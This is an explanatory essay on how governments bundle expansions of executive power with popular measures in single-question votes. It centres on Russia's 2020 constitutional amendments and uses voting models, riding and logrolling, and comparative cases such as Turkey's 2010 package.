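# Bundling expansions of executive power with popular measures in a single ballot

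## What does it mean to bundle new executive powers with popular measures?

In the summer of 2020, Russians cast a single yes-or-no vote on more than 200 amendments to their constitution. The amendments included a guaranteed minimum pension and a clause that allowed Vladimir Putin, who was due to leave office in 2024, to run for president twice more. A voter who wanted the pension but not the longer presidency had to accept both or reject both.

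Governments in several countries have put a measure giving a leader more power, or more time in power, on the ballot together with popular measures, so that voters must give one answer to the whole package. If the yes side wins, the leader can point to a majority, but it is much harder to tell what that majority wanted, since people who wanted a better pension and people who supported the leader cast the same vote. Gershkovich (2020), in *‘All We Have Is Putin’*, reported on the last day of the Russian vote that critics saw the clause on presidential terms as the reason for the single question. Putin left that clause out of his final appeal to voters.

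### The main terms

A *package vote* is one yes-or-no vote on several measures that could have gone to the voters separately. Two measures voted on separately have four possible results: both pass, neither passes, or either one passes without the other. A single question allows only the first two. In 2010 the Turkish government put twenty-six constitutional amendments to voters as one question. *Twenty-Six Amendments, but Only One Vote* (Houston, 2021) focuses on this vote. Twenty-six separate questions would have allowed about 67 million combinations of results (2 to the power of 26) instead of two.

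The *power clause* is the part of a package that enlarges the proposer's authority, prolongs it, or frees it from checks. Russia's package did all three. Besides the extra terms, the president gained the power to appoint the heads of the military, police and security services and to dismiss judges of the two highest courts, according to *From the Russian Constitution to Putin's Constitution* (Zotééva, 2020). A power clause need not be unpopular. The Moscow Times (2020) quoted a 79-year-old woman in Vladivostok who thought yearly pension rises very important and had no problem with the president's extra terms. A mid-June survey by the sociologist Sergey Belanovsky found the extra terms to be the least popular amendment, Fair Observer reported, but this does not show that a majority opposed them.

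A *popular clause* is a part of the package that most voters would approve if they could vote on it alone. That separate vote usually doesn't happen, so the evidence comes from polls. In a January 2020 poll reproduced by the data service Statista, 91% of Russian respondents had a rather positive view of regular pension increases, and 90% had the same view of a minimum wage no lower than the subsistence level.

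A *term reset* is a change under which the terms a president has already served no longer count towards the limit. A constitution can combine a reset with a limit that looks strict. Russia's amended constitution bars anyone from serving a third term as president, but Putin may stay in office until 2036 because his earlier terms no longer count. A reset does not have to be written into the constitution. Alberto Fujimori of Peru called a constitutional assembly and then argued that the new constitution had restarted the count. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* lists this strategy among several ways around term limits.

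The *agenda setter* is whoever decides what goes to the vote, and in what combination. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gave this name to officials, such as a school superintendent, who alone may propose a budget to the voters. If the voters reject the proposal, they get the status quo, which the law generally fixes in advance. A person who would have liked a smaller budget therefore still votes yes as long as the proposal is better than the status quo, so in the model the official asks for the largest budget that half of the voters will accept. That official chooses only the size of the budget, while someone who drafts a package vote also chooses which measures share the question, and can win over reluctant voters by adding something they want instead of by asking for less.

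A *single-subject rule* limits bundling by requiring a bill or ballot measure to deal with only one subject. Houston counts forty-three American states that have some form of this rule in their constitutions. Its purposes include preventing *riding*, or attaching a measure that most voters oppose to one that most support, and *logrolling*, in which several minorities combine their separate proposals to win a majority. A *separate-vote rule* requires that voters decide on each constitutional amendment separately.

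### Three forms of package

The Russian and Turkish votes used the simplest form of bundling, a list of amendments under one question. The old constitution stays in force apart from the listed changes, so a government that wants to split the list can often do so by putting more questions on the ballot. Turkey's constitution expressly provides for parliament to decide which provisions voters consider together and which they consider individually. Houston writes that opposition parties and civil society groups repeatedly asked for separate votes in 2010, but the governing party insisted on a single vote.

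A single question can also cover a whole new constitution. In March 2026, the question put to voters in Kazakhstan began "Do you accept the new Constitution of the Republic of Kazakhstan" and then gave the date the draft had appeared in the media, according to the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2026). The draft merged the two chambers of parliament and gave the president the right to appoint all government officials. An analyst quoted in Arab News' *Kazakhs vote in referendum on new constitution that could keep the president* (2026) thought the draft might also let President Tokayev claim that his term limit had been reset.

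It is harder to object on principle to a bundle that forms a whole new constitution, because a new constitution is meant to replace the old one entirely. Lawyers call this a *total revision*, and many rules against packages make an exception for it. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), guidance from the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, the Venice Commission, includes this exception. As a result, a leader whose list of amendments would break such a rule has a reason to propose a new constitution instead.

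In the remaining form, which looks like separate voting, a government prints several questions but provides that none of the measures takes effect unless all of them pass. Suppose Russians had answered one question on pensions and another on presidential terms, under a law that cancelled both changes if either failed. They could have voted yes on pensions and no on terms, and the count would have shown how many did so, but they could not have obtained that result. If the terms change had failed, the pension change would have failed too, so anyone who preferred both changes to neither had a reason to vote yes twice. The link can also run in only one direction, so that the pension change depends on the terms change but not the reverse. Either arrangement might satisfy a separate-vote rule that a court reads literally, because each amendment has its own question, so the better test is whether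 each measure can take effect alone.

### Necessary and chosen combinations

Bundling is not suspect in itself, because constitutions are compromises. The smaller regions of a country may accept a strong central government because they get a second chamber in which their votes weigh more. If voters could then approve the central government but reject the chamber, the larger regions would get what they wanted without making the concession they had promised. The smaller regions would never have agreed if they had known this could happen.

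Some provisions only work together. In April 2026, Maldivians voted on a single proposal to hold presidential and parliamentary elections on the same day in 2028 and to shorten the sitting parliament's term (Wikipedia, *2026 Maldivian constitutional referendum*). The parliamentary election could hardly move to that date unless the sitting parliament's term ended early.

A combination is *necessary* if at least one part would not work without the other, and *chosen* if each part could take effect alone. The Venice Commission uses a similar test. It asks for an "intrinsic connection" between the parts of a question, because people may favour one part and oppose another. But connection is a looser idea than necessity. A longer presidency and a presidential power to dismiss judges both concern the president's office, so a lenient court might call them connected, even though either would work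 without the other.

Changes that have to be made together may still give the executive a great deal of power. DW (2026) reported that Guinea-Bissau's military rulers held a vote in August 2026 on replacing what they described as a parliamentary system with a presidential one. Such a change affects how the prime minister is chosen and what the president may do, and these have to change together. The change may be dangerous, but voters who face such a question are at least deciding about presidential power.

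A bargain between rival groups also combines measures that could operate separately, but each side gives something up to get the other's consent, and either can refuse the deal. In the Russian package and the other cases that matter here, no rival party negotiates the combination. The proposer gains the power, decides what to combine, and could have offered the popular part alone.

Russia met all three conditions. The pension proposal was public in January 2020, while the term reset came only with the last set of amendments, by March. As Zotééva points out, the constitution did not require a popular vote. Some of the other clauses changed little in law. The family code, for instance, already defined marriage as a union of a man and a woman. OSW, a Warsaw institute that studies Russia and its neighbours, judged that the reform in essence strengthened the presidency and made it possible for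 Putin to remain in office until 2036, in a package that also promised indexed social benefits.

The Turkish package of 2010 also fits the description, though less neatly, because much of the power went to the governing party, which gained a stronger hold on judicial appointments. In the same vote, Turks approved collective bargaining provisions for state employees and an ombudsman's office. Houston, following the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon, calls such provisions "constitutional bribes". The phrase is harsh for rights that many Turks had reason to want, but it describes the proposer's motive for including them.

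The problem changes if any one of the three conditions is missing. If the government gains no power from the package, it may be using the package to win support for a wasteful project, which is a more ordinary fault. If an independent body decides how to divide the questions, the leader cannot combine them. If the popular measure depends on the new power, a voter who accepts both is accepting a power that the measure requires.

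### Referendums, plebiscites and votes with no rival candidate

Writers on these votes use both "referendum" and "plebiscite", and newspapers sometimes use them interchangeably in one story. In *Referendum*, Morel (2012) defines a referendum as a direct vote by the people on an issue or policy, unlike an election, in which they choose who will decide for them. "Plebiscite" comes from the Latin for a law enacted by the common people. The word has since acquired negative connotations, although historians also use it neutrally for votes on sovereignty and borders.

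Scholars disagree about what makes a vote a "plebiscite", a term often used pejoratively. Morel observes that the word often describes a referendum that is really about whether one person should take or keep power, and her examples include de Gaulle's referendums in democratic France. CSPP's *Referendum or plebiscite*, a note from a research centre at the University of Strathclyde, defines a plebiscite as an unfree vote in an undemocratic system, unlike a referendum, which is competitive and which either side has a chance of winning. *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* (Penadés and Velasco, 2023) applies the term to any vote whose question and timing the executive controls. Direct Democracy Navigator's *Authority referendum* cites other scholars who reserve it for one-off votes that the authorities call without a standing procedure in the constitution.

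Russia's 2020 vote qualifies as a plebiscite on most of these definitions, but whether a vote bundles measures is a separate question. Even a fair referendum with an honest count can make voters accept or reject two measures together. Dictators sometimes ask a single plain question, as Augusto Pinochet did in 1988, when Chileans voted on whether he should rule for another eight years.

After Pinochet lost his plebiscite, an opposition newspaper wrote that he "ran alone and finished in second place". The joke is accurate because discontented voters in a constitutional vote don't need another candidate to support, as they would in an election. They need only prefer the status quo, which wins whenever the proposal fails. Italian voters in 2026 rejected an amendment to separate the functions of judges and prosecutors, as the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA notes, and Maldivian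 voters rejected their proposal the same year, with 68.7% against.

Penadés and Velasco call the Chilean case misleading because dictators who hold plebiscites almost never lose them. The political scientist Robin Gut, interviewed for Swissinfo's *What Chile's 1988 referendum can teach democrats today*, gives Uruguay in 1980, Poland in 1987 and Zimbabwe in 2000 as other examples of such defeats.

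The lack of a rival also limits what a "no" vote can achieve, since the proposer stays in office. Zimbabwe's government lost by 697,754 votes to 578,210, and Africa Confidential's *Saying no to the yes-men* (2000) warned within days that this did not guarantee the opposition victory in the elections due that April. Voters also cannot hold out for a better offer when only one body may make offers, as Romer and Rosenthal observed of budget votes. A Russian who voted against the package in 2020 was voting to keep the old constitution, without the new pension guarantee, and could only hope that the government would one day propose the guarantee separately.

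## Why can a package pass when its power clause would lose alone?

Someone who mildly dislikes a longer presidency but badly wants a pension guarantee will probably vote for a package that contains both. If enough people reason this way, the power clause becomes law even though most voters would have rejected it on its own.

### One hundred voters

Suppose a package combines a pension guarantee, worth bᵢ to voter i, with a power clause, worth pᵢ to the same voter. Either value is negative if the voter opposes that change, and the status quo is worth zero. Models of voting usually start from *separable preferences*, meaning a voter's view of one measure does not depend on whether the other passes. The value of the package is then the sum of its parts, so voter i accepts it when bᵢ + pᵢ > 0, but would accept the power clause alone only when pᵢ > 0.

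| Group | Voters | Power clause | Guarantee | Package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalists | 35 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Pension seekers | 30 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Constitutionalists | 25 | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| Refusers | 10 | −3 | −1 | −4 |

The power clause loses 35 votes to 65 on its own, since only the loyalists want it. The guarantee wins 90 to 10 on its own. When the two are combined in one question, the package passes 65 to 35.

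The package passes because of the pension seekers, who object to the power clause by only 1 point and value the guarantee at 3. The constitutionalists also want the guarantee, but not enough to accept a loss of 4. The result therefore depends heavily on how strongly people object, which a yes-or-no poll on each clause does not measure. If the pension seekers objected to the power clause by 4 points instead of 1, the separate votes would come out the same, but the package would lose by 35 to 65.

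In this example, the loyalists and the pension seekers form a majority of 65 that prefers the package to the status quo. Everyone except the loyalists forms another majority of 65, which prefers the guarantee alone to the package. Only the pension seekers belong to both majorities, and the ballot gives them no way to show that they prefer the guarantee alone.

The package is worth a total of 75 points to the hundred voters, and the guarantee alone is worth 165, so the power clause lowers the total by 90. Adding points across voters assumes that a point means the same to everybody, which can't be checked through an election, but counting votes doesn't require that assumption.

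Voters must value a single popular clause highly for it to carry the power clause. A proposer without such a clause can use several less valued ones. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) assumes that every issue matters equally to every voter. A voter who likes one measure and dislikes another is then indifferent to the pair, and a third measure decides their vote. In the paper's smallest example, five voters face three measures. One voter likes all three, one likes the first and second, one likes the first and third, one likes only the first, and one likes none. The bundle passes by three to two, although the second and third measures have only two supporters each.

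Jones and colleagues also tried the method on real opinions. They drew 1,000 imaginary committees of 31 people from a 2020 American election survey and searched, for each committee, for the grouping of 11 issues that would do most damage to the majority's wishes. Every committee had a grouping that made most of the issues go against the majority, usually seven or eight of them and in one committee ten. Bundles put together at random did slightly more good than harm on average, so the danger lies in letting someone who knows the voters' opinions choose the combination.

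The study's hypothetical agenda setter knew every member's view on every issue, and no government knows that much about its electorate. But a government with a package vote has an easier task, because it needs to carry only one unpopular clause and can fill the rest with popular measures. The study left out the four issues on which respondents agreed most, and such issues make good popular clauses.

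### Riding and logrolling

The pension package is a case of riding. In *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, Gilbert (2006) distinguishes riding from logrolling by whether anyone made an exchange, though lawyers have often treated riding as a type of logrolling. In a logroll, people accept a measure they dislike in exchange for support for one they want. Opponents of a rider also vote for it, but its supporters give them nothing in return.

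Gilbert gives the example of a ten-member legislature in which only a three-member committee can send bills to the floor, and the floor cannot amend them. Bill A is worth 5 to each of the seven ordinary members and 3 to each committee member. Bill B is worth −4 to each ordinary member and 5 to each committee member. If the committee combines A and B into one bill, it is worth 1 to each ordinary member and 8 to each committee member, so all ten vote yes. A measure that seven of the ten oppose can therefore pass unanimously as part of a package. The combined bill is worth 31 in total, against 44 for A alone. The committee members wanted A anyway, so the other seven gained nothing by accepting B.

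For comparison, here is a logroll among a hundred voters. Forty in the north want a railway (+3) and would rather not pay for a harbour in the south (−1). Forty in the south want the harbour (+3) and would rather not pay for the railway (−1). The other twenty want neither project (−1 for each). The railway alone loses by 40 to 60, and so does the harbour. Together they win by 80 to 20, and the total value to all voters rises from zero to 120.

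In both cases a measure passes that would have failed alone. But the northerners needed the harbour to get their railway, because no majority wanted the railway, whereas the pension seekers could have had the guarantee alone if the government had put it to a vote. Gilbert credits the legal scholar Daniel Lowenstein with observing that logrolling moves a majority up its list of preferences and riding moves a majority down. The pension package is a move down from the guarantee alone, but it leaves 65 voters better off than they are under the status quo.

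The totals do not reliably show whether a package is a logroll or contains a rider. If each of the twenty voters who want neither project stood to lose 5 points on the railway and 5 on the harbour, the logroll would leave the hundred voters worse off by a total of 40 points. If the loyalists valued the power clause at 5 instead of 2, the pension package would be worth 180, more than the guarantee alone, but the power clause would still be a rider with 35 supporters. Gilbert gets the same two reversals with his own figures and concludes that the distinction concerns how a measure passes and does not determine whether it does good.

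Gilbert's definition becomes awkward when the proposer firmly controls the agenda. If the committee had threatened to hold back A unless the others took B, Gilbert would call the result a logroll, since each side would be giving something up. By that reasoning, a president who would otherwise block a pension guarantee has struck a bargain with the voters, and the more completely a leader controls what reaches the ballot, the easier it is to describe any rider as a deal. One test of such a claim is whether the proposer had already offered the popular measure without the rider. In Russia the pension proposal was public some weeks before the term reset appeared, which makes the reset look more like a rider than a condition for getting the pension.

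### How much power can the proposer add?

The proposer can also choose how much power the clause grants, which we have so far treated as fixed. In Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter model, a school official asks for the largest budget that will pass. Similarly, the proposer of a package can add power until the deciding voters barely prefer the package to the status quo.

Let s be the size of the power clause, with s = 1 for the version in the table, and suppose that each voter's gain or loss from the clause is proportional to s. Voter i then accepts the package when bᵢ + s·pᵢ > 0. The constitutionalists accept any s below ½, because at ½ their loss of 4 is halved and cancels the 2 points they gain from the guarantee. The pension seekers accept any s below 3. A proposer who wants 90 votes out of 100 therefore has to keep s below ½, but any s between ½ and 3 still wins 65 to 35, so a proposer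 who only wants to win can go almost to 3.

At s = 3 the pension seekers gain nothing from the package, but it still passes because Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. The loyalists gain 7 points each, while the 35 constitutionalists and refusers lose 10 each, which leaves the total 105 points below the status quo. In all, 65 voters are no better off than if the government had proposed nothing.

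Câmara and Eguia (2017), in *Slicing and Bundling*, study a proposer who faces a simple majority vote and wants to pass as much of a programme as possible. They prove that whatever passes leaves at least half of the voters no better off than before, unless the whole programme could have passed in one bill or nothing could pass at all. If a majority clearly gained, the proposer could add something else.

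The limit also depends on what happens if voters reject the package. Suppose that inflation is reducing the value of pensions, so that without the guarantee every voter will end up 2 points worse off than today. The contents of the package are the same, but the pension seekers will now accept a power clause of any size below 5, and the constitutionalists' limit rises from one half to s = 1.

In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department that likes large projects asks three voters to approve a replacement for an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one they will accept, although in an ordinary cost-benefit calculation the best size for a new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a project that all three voters would prefer to be cheaper. The voter whose consent sets the limit changes with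 the condition of the old bridge, so a proposer cannot simply tailor the project to the middle voter.

They proposed a real test in Oregon, where a school district whose voters rejected the budget fell back on a sum that the law derived from its 1916 spending. In many districts that sum was zero. The model predicts that those districts will approve higher budgets than similar ones with a comfortable amount to fall back on. If voters could choose among competing proposals, the fall-back amount should make no difference. The model also implies, oddly, that voters can be better off when officials may levy a modest tax without asking them, because a threat to close the schools is then less effective.

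The school official cannot change the fall-back, but a national government often can, because it can use ordinary legislation to decide how bad things will be if the vote fails. If it raises pensions in the spring, it has less to offer voters in a summer package. Under the model, a leader who is planning a power clause therefore has a reason to leave a popular grievance unaddressed until the vote.

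These calculations assume that the proposer knows what voters want and that all of them turn out. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) extended the analysis to uncertain turnout and to a series of votes. A government unsure of its support would presumably ask for less than the maximum, to leave itself a margin.

Splitting a package into several questions does not necessarily restrain the proposer, who may still decide what goes into each. In one of Câmara and Eguia's examples, three voters each gain 3 from one policy and lose 2 from each of the two others. Each policy would fail alone by one vote to two. A single bill containing all three would also fail, because each voter would lose 1 overall. But the proposer can cut each policy in half and pair halves of different policies in three bills, each of which passes with two votes. All three policies then become law, and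 every voter is 1 point worse off. Câmara and Eguia also find that when voters rank the policies in the same order, limiting the proposer to one bill can only help them. This result favours a single package only over several packages designed by the same proposer.

### Overlooking the clause and accepting it

The pension seekers in the table see the power clause and dislike it, but they vote yes because they value the guarantee more. Voters may also vote yes because they missed the clause, in which case they act as if pᵢ were zero.

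Gilbert describes a large American spending bill from November 2004 that contained a provision that would have let two committee chairmen look at any American's tax return. The Senate majority leader said he did not know who had put it there. Legislators have staff to read bills, but they also work in a rush. In some sessions of American state legislatures, 30 to 40 percent of the bills that pass get final approval in the last week. Voters who face a long list of amendments have less help and less reason to read it closely.

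If the constitutionalists in the table overlooked the power clause, the package would win by 90 to 10. More importantly, when enough voters overlook the clause, there is no limit on how much power the proposer can ask for. At s = 4, the pension seekers would reject the package if they understood it, and only the 35 loyalists would vote yes. But if 16 of the 55 other voters who want the guarantee overlook the clause, the package passes with 51 votes. The proposer could then enlarge the clause without losing those 16 votes, as long as those voters still didn't notice it.

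The distinction matters most for the choice of remedy. A clear ballot paper and an honest campaign would help people who have missed the clause, but only a separate question would help a pension seeker who has read every line and still votes yes. The two explanations can be hard to tell apart from outside. When Putin left the extra terms out of his last appeal to voters, he may have kept some people from thinking about the clause, or he may simply have reminded people who knew about it why they wanted the rest. Surveys that test what voters knew can separate the two explanations in a way that the voting result cannot.

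Informed opponents of the power clause may still vote for the package because they can't count on a better offer if it fails. Legislators can strike out a rider, bargain over it, or reject the bill and expect it to return without the rider. Cooter and Gilbert (2006), in *Chaos, Direct Democracy, and the Single Subject Rule*, argue that riders are more dangerous in popular votes because voters can do none of this, and they base a legal test for ballot measures on that argument. A measure that fails at the polls may never return, since sponsors who cared mainly about the rider have no reason to propose the popular part without it.

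A pension seeker gets 2 points if the package passes. Its defeat brings them 3 points if the government later offers the guarantee alone, and none otherwise. They therefore gain from defeating it only if the chance of a separate offer is better than two in three. Even then, at least 16 of the 30 pension seekers would have to vote against the package to defeat it, and they have no way to coordinate.

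### When one measure depends on the other

The analysis above assumes separable preferences. Without them, a voter's value for the package is no longer bᵢ + pᵢ, and separate votes can also produce poor outcomes.

In *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker imagine one proposition for longer prison sentences and another for new prisons. A voter who thinks the jails are already overcrowded may want both to pass, prefer neither as a second choice, and consider longer sentences without new prisons the worst result. That voter can't decide how to vote on sentences without knowing whether the prison proposition will pass. Another voter might want one of two bond issues to pass, but not both, for fear of damaging the state's credit.

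Two propositions have four possible results, which a voter can rank in 24 ways. Only 8 of those rankings are separable, meaning that the voter's preference on each proposition doesn't depend on the result of the other. With three propositions, 384 of 40,320 possible rankings are separable, or less than 1 percent. Real voters do not pick a ranking at random, so these proportions don't measure how many voters have separable preferences.

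Separate votes can turn out badly. Suppose a government proposes two measures, emergency powers for the president and parliamentary oversight of those powers. A hundred voters rank the possible outcomes as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Powers only | Both | Neither | Oversight only |
| 35 | Both | Neither | Oversight only | Powers only |
| 25 | Neither | Oversight only | Both | Powers only |

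If everyone votes for their first choice on two separate questions, the powers pass by 75 to 25 and the oversight fails by 35 to 65. The president gets powers without oversight, which 60 of the 100 voters rank last of the four possible results, so each of the other three would beat it 60 to 40 head-to-head. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that majority votes on separate questions can produce an outcome that loses to every alternative when some voters have non-separable preferences. They also report a related voting paradox in an actual internet vote. In the emergency-powers example, the 25 opponents of the powers could have prevented the outcome by voting for oversight, but they would have had to guess that the powers would pass. A single question on both measures would have produced powers with oversight, by 75 to 25.

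So bundling can protect voters when the parts depend on one another. Other arrangements would work here too. If the country voted on the powers first and on oversight after the result was known, the 25 opponents would see that the powers had passed and join the 35 who want both, so oversight would pass by 60 to 40. Lacy and Niou find that voting in sequence avoids outcomes that lose to every alternative. But the order can affect which outcome wins, and Xia and coauthors show that when voters act strategically, a sequence of votes can still end in a result that every voter ranks near the bottom. Brams and colleagues would let people vote on the combinations themselves, which is practical for two or three related propositions (four or eight combinations) but hardly for more.

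Separate votes can produce strange results even when preferences are separable. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, show that the winning combination may be the one with the fewest supporters. If three people vote yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes, all three measures pass, though nobody voted for all three. They found a real instance in the ballots of about 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters on California's 28 propositions in 1990. This is unsurprising, since 28 propositions allow some 268 million combinations, and voters may still be content with most of the result. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) describes a more troubling possibility, Anscombe's paradox, in which the majority wins on every issue but a majority of voters disagree with most of the decisions.

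Whether preferences are separable depends on the measures, and surveys can test it. *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections* (Lacy and Niou, 2013) reports a 2004 survey that asked Americans what they wanted to happen to taxes if education spending fell by a quarter, and then if it rose by a quarter. About 54 percent gave answers that depended on the spending. For free trade and the privatisation of Social Security, the American state pension, the figure was 24 percent in one direction and 10 percent in the other. Only about 3 percent gave answers on background checks for gun buyers that depended on whether assault weapons were banned.

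A leader may claim that a pension guarantee is safe only if the person who promised it stays in office, and some voters may agree. For them the two measures are linked, so a single question is fair. Pollsters can estimate how many such voters there are by asking people whether they want the longer presidency if the guarantee passes, and whether they want it if the guarantee fails. The pension seekers in the first table would say no both times. Either a government defending a package or critics attacking it could use this method.

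## How was Russia's 2020 package put together and put to the vote?

The Russian package took shape in two months, between Putin's address to parliament on 15 January 2020 and 14 March, when he signed the amendments into law. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the public vote until the summer.

### From the January address to the July vote

At a press conference in December 2019, Putin ruled out a new constitution and said that any reform of the existing one needed care and extensive public debate, according to *“Everlasting Putin” and the reform of the Russian Constitution* (Domańska, 2020). Four weeks later, in his annual address to parliament, he proposed a moderate increase in parliament's powers and guarantees on pensions and the minimum wage, but did not propose resetting anyone's term count.

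The bill Putin sent to the State Duma, the lower house, on 20 January would have tightened the limit on presidential terms. The old constitution barred anyone from serving more than two terms in succession, so Putin had been able to return as president in 2012 after four years as prime minister. The bill deleted "in succession". The legal scholar Sergei Belov points out in *The Content of the 2020 Constitutional Amendments in Russia* that Putin and his predecessor Dmitry Medvedev would both have been barred from returning after a break. Agaltsova, a lawyer at the human rights centre Memorial, recalled that many people were relieved because they thought the president was preparing to leave.

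Putin also set up a working group of 75 people to collect proposals. It included politicians, athletes, doctors and artists, but only about ten lawyers. Belov (2021), in *2020 Constitutional Amendments in Russia*, notes that nobody defined its legal role. The group received more than 900 proposals. Putin went through a selection of them at meetings on 13 and 26 February and accepted or rejected each one, so he still set the agenda.

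On 2 March Putin sent the Duma another set of amendments, on marriage, faith in God and the memory of the country's past. On 10 March Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman in space and by then a Duma deputy, proposed the term reset during the bill's second reading. Putin came and spoke in the chamber, and the deputies approved the reset the same day. Domańska calls the session "a carefully orchestrated spectacle".

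The remaining steps took less than a week. Both houses had passed the bill by the end of 11 March, two-thirds of the regional parliaments had approved it by 12 March, and Putin signed it on 14 March. The Constitutional Court approved it on 16 March, six days after Tereshkova's proposal.

Putin had planned the popular vote for 22 April, but the pandemic forced a postponement to 1 July, with early voting from 25 June (*2020 amendments to the Constitution of Russia*). Legislators had almost no time to consider the reset, but voters had sixteen weeks to hear about it instead of six, so it was no longer a surprise by July.

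The ballot paper carried a single question: "Do you approve the amendments to the Constitution of the Russian Federation?" Officially, 57.7 million people (77.92%) voted yes and 15.7 million (21.27%) voted no (Irisova, 2020). Official turnout was 67.97%.

### What the amendments changed

*Suspect peaks in Russia's “referendum” results* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenitchnikov, 2020) counts 206 amendments. The amending law arranges them under 46 numbered points, so the count depends on what one treats as a separate change. Together they made the constitution about 40% longer, according to Turchenko's *Putin’s fundamental amendment*. The main changes fall into four groups.

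| Group | Main changes | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential power | The term reset; general leadership of the government; appointment of the defence, security, interior, justice and foreign ministers; the right to propose the removal of senior judges; immunity for former presidents | 81, 83, 92.1 |
| Social guarantees | A minimum wage no lower than the subsistence level; pension increases at least once a year; indexation of benefits | 75 |
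| Traditional values | Marriage as a union of a man and a woman; a mention of faith in God; protection of "historical truth"; children as the top priority of state policy | 67.1, 72 |
| Sovereignty | A ban on giving up territory or calling for it; no enforcement of international decisions that rest on a reading of treaties contrary to the constitution; no foreign citizenship for senior officials | 67, 77–79, 81 |

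The new presidential powers went well beyond the reset. The president can now choose which ministries to run directly and which to leave to the prime minister. He must consult the upper house, the Federation Council, on appointments to the security posts, but its opinion does not bind him. The amendments also cut the Constitutional Court from 19 judges to 11 and allowed the president to ask it to review bills before he signs them. Zotééva reports that Tamara Morshchakova, a former judge of the court, regards this review as an extension of the presidential veto. The president cannot veto a bill that parliament has passed with a large enough majority, but he can now send it to the court, which may find it unconstitutional.

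Some of these changes wrote existing practice into the constitution. Putin already controlled much of the state informally, and Domańska argues that the reform made this control a formal power of the presidency. A successor without Putin's personal authority would still inherit that power.

The social guarantees largely repeated existing law. Turchenko points out that the pension law already provided for yearly indexation and the Labour Code already set the minimum wage at or above the subsistence level. Putting these promises in the constitution gave them some extra protection, since parliament could have repealed the earlier laws by an ordinary vote. But the new Article 75 leaves the procedure for indexing pensions to ordinary legislation and does not fix the size of the increase. The government could therefore offer voters a constitutional guarantee without committing itself to much new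 spending.

Much of the sovereignty group also repeated earlier rules. Since 2015, for example, the Constitutional Court had been able to rule that Russia could not carry out an international court's decision. The territorial clause had a clearer effect. Weeks after the vote, parliament extended the legal definition of extremism to cover the "alienation" of Russian territory, and Zotééva warned that people could now face prosecution for calling the 2014 events in Crimea an annexation.

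### The reset clause

Two paragraphs of Article 81 reset the count of presidential terms. Paragraph 3 bars anyone from being president for more than two terms. Paragraph 3.1 applies that limit to anyone who has held or now holds the office "without taking into account" the terms they had served when the amendment took effect, so Putin's four terms and Medvedev's one do not count. The amending law, *Law of the Russian Federation on an Amendment to the Constitution* (Central Election Commission of Russia, 2020), repeats the exemption in its closing provisions, which leaves courts little room to read it any other way.

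The January bill would have permanently barred Putin from the presidency once his term ended. The final version lets him stay until 2036 but limits anyone who first becomes president after him to two terms in a lifetime. Domańska describes this lifetime limit, which does not yet restrain Putin, as the only real weakening of the presidency in the reform.

Article 81 is itself a small package, because a voter who liked a strict two-term limit could get it only with the exemption for Putin and Medvedev.

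The Constitutional Court accepted the exemption after a review that took about two days. According to Agaltsova's summary, the judges reasoned that a democracy needs limits on presidential terms but must also let people choose the leader they want, and that the legislature may balance the two in light of economic conditions and threats to society. They added that a president who runs again can still lose, since challengers are free to criticise while the president has to show results. Turchenko, however, thought a defeat for Putin was virtually impossible, because the authorities restrict competition, put pressure on voters and falsify counts.

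### A vote with its own rules

The basic principles, bill of rights and amendment rules in Russia's constitution (chapters 1, 2 and 9) can change only through a new constitution, which requires a special Constitutional Assembly. Parliament has never passed the law needed to convene one. Chapters 3 to 8 are easier to amend. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of the Duma, three-quarters of the Federation Council and two-thirds of the regional parliaments, but no popular vote.

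The drafters put every change into chapters 3 to 8, evidently to avoid the harder procedure, as Socher (2020) observes. As a result, the mention of God and the clause on historical truth are oddly placed in the chapter on the federal structure, next to rules about borders and regional languages. Critics argued that the social guarantees belonged with the rights in chapter 2. Belov replies that these clauses set out duties of the state and do not give individuals new rights. That is a fair reading of the pension clause, but it also means that a pensioner could claim little under it.

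By 12 March the amendments had met every condition the constitution sets for amending it. Ella Pamfilova, the head of the Central Election Commission, acknowledged on 20 March that the popular vote was taking place only because the president wanted it. Putin had said in 2012 that he could have changed the constitution through parliament, without a national vote.

The amending law created the vote and made the changes depend on it. It had three articles, which took effect one after another:

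1. Article 3 came into force first and required the president to ask the Constitutional Court for its approval.
2. Once the court had approved, Article 2 came into force and authorised the popular vote.
3. If more than half of those taking part voted yes, Article 1, which contained all the amendments, would come into force.

Belov notes that this arrangement was circular, since the court's power to review the law came from that same law. The arrangement also fixed the form of the question, because the law did not provide for approving only part of Article 1.

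Officials called the event an "all-Russia vote", a term new to Russian law. Because it was not legally a referendum, the rules on referendums, including those on campaign funding, did not apply. The vote had no minimum turnout, whereas a referendum on a new constitution needs at least 50%. Opponents who stayed at home, as the opposition politician Alexei Navalny urged, therefore could not invalidate the result and only made it easier for the yes side to reach a majority. Only public chambers, which are advisory bodies controlled by the executive, could appoint observers.

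### The 1998 law on interrelated changes

Russia already had a rule that should have prevented such a package. Article 2 of the 1998 federal law on how parliament amends the constitution allows an amending law to contain only interrelated changes. The law's title must also reflect the substance of the amendment. Galimova (2020), in *La Legge di Emendamento alla Costituzione della Federazione di Russia*, explains that the purpose is to stop unwanted changes from passing alongside others.

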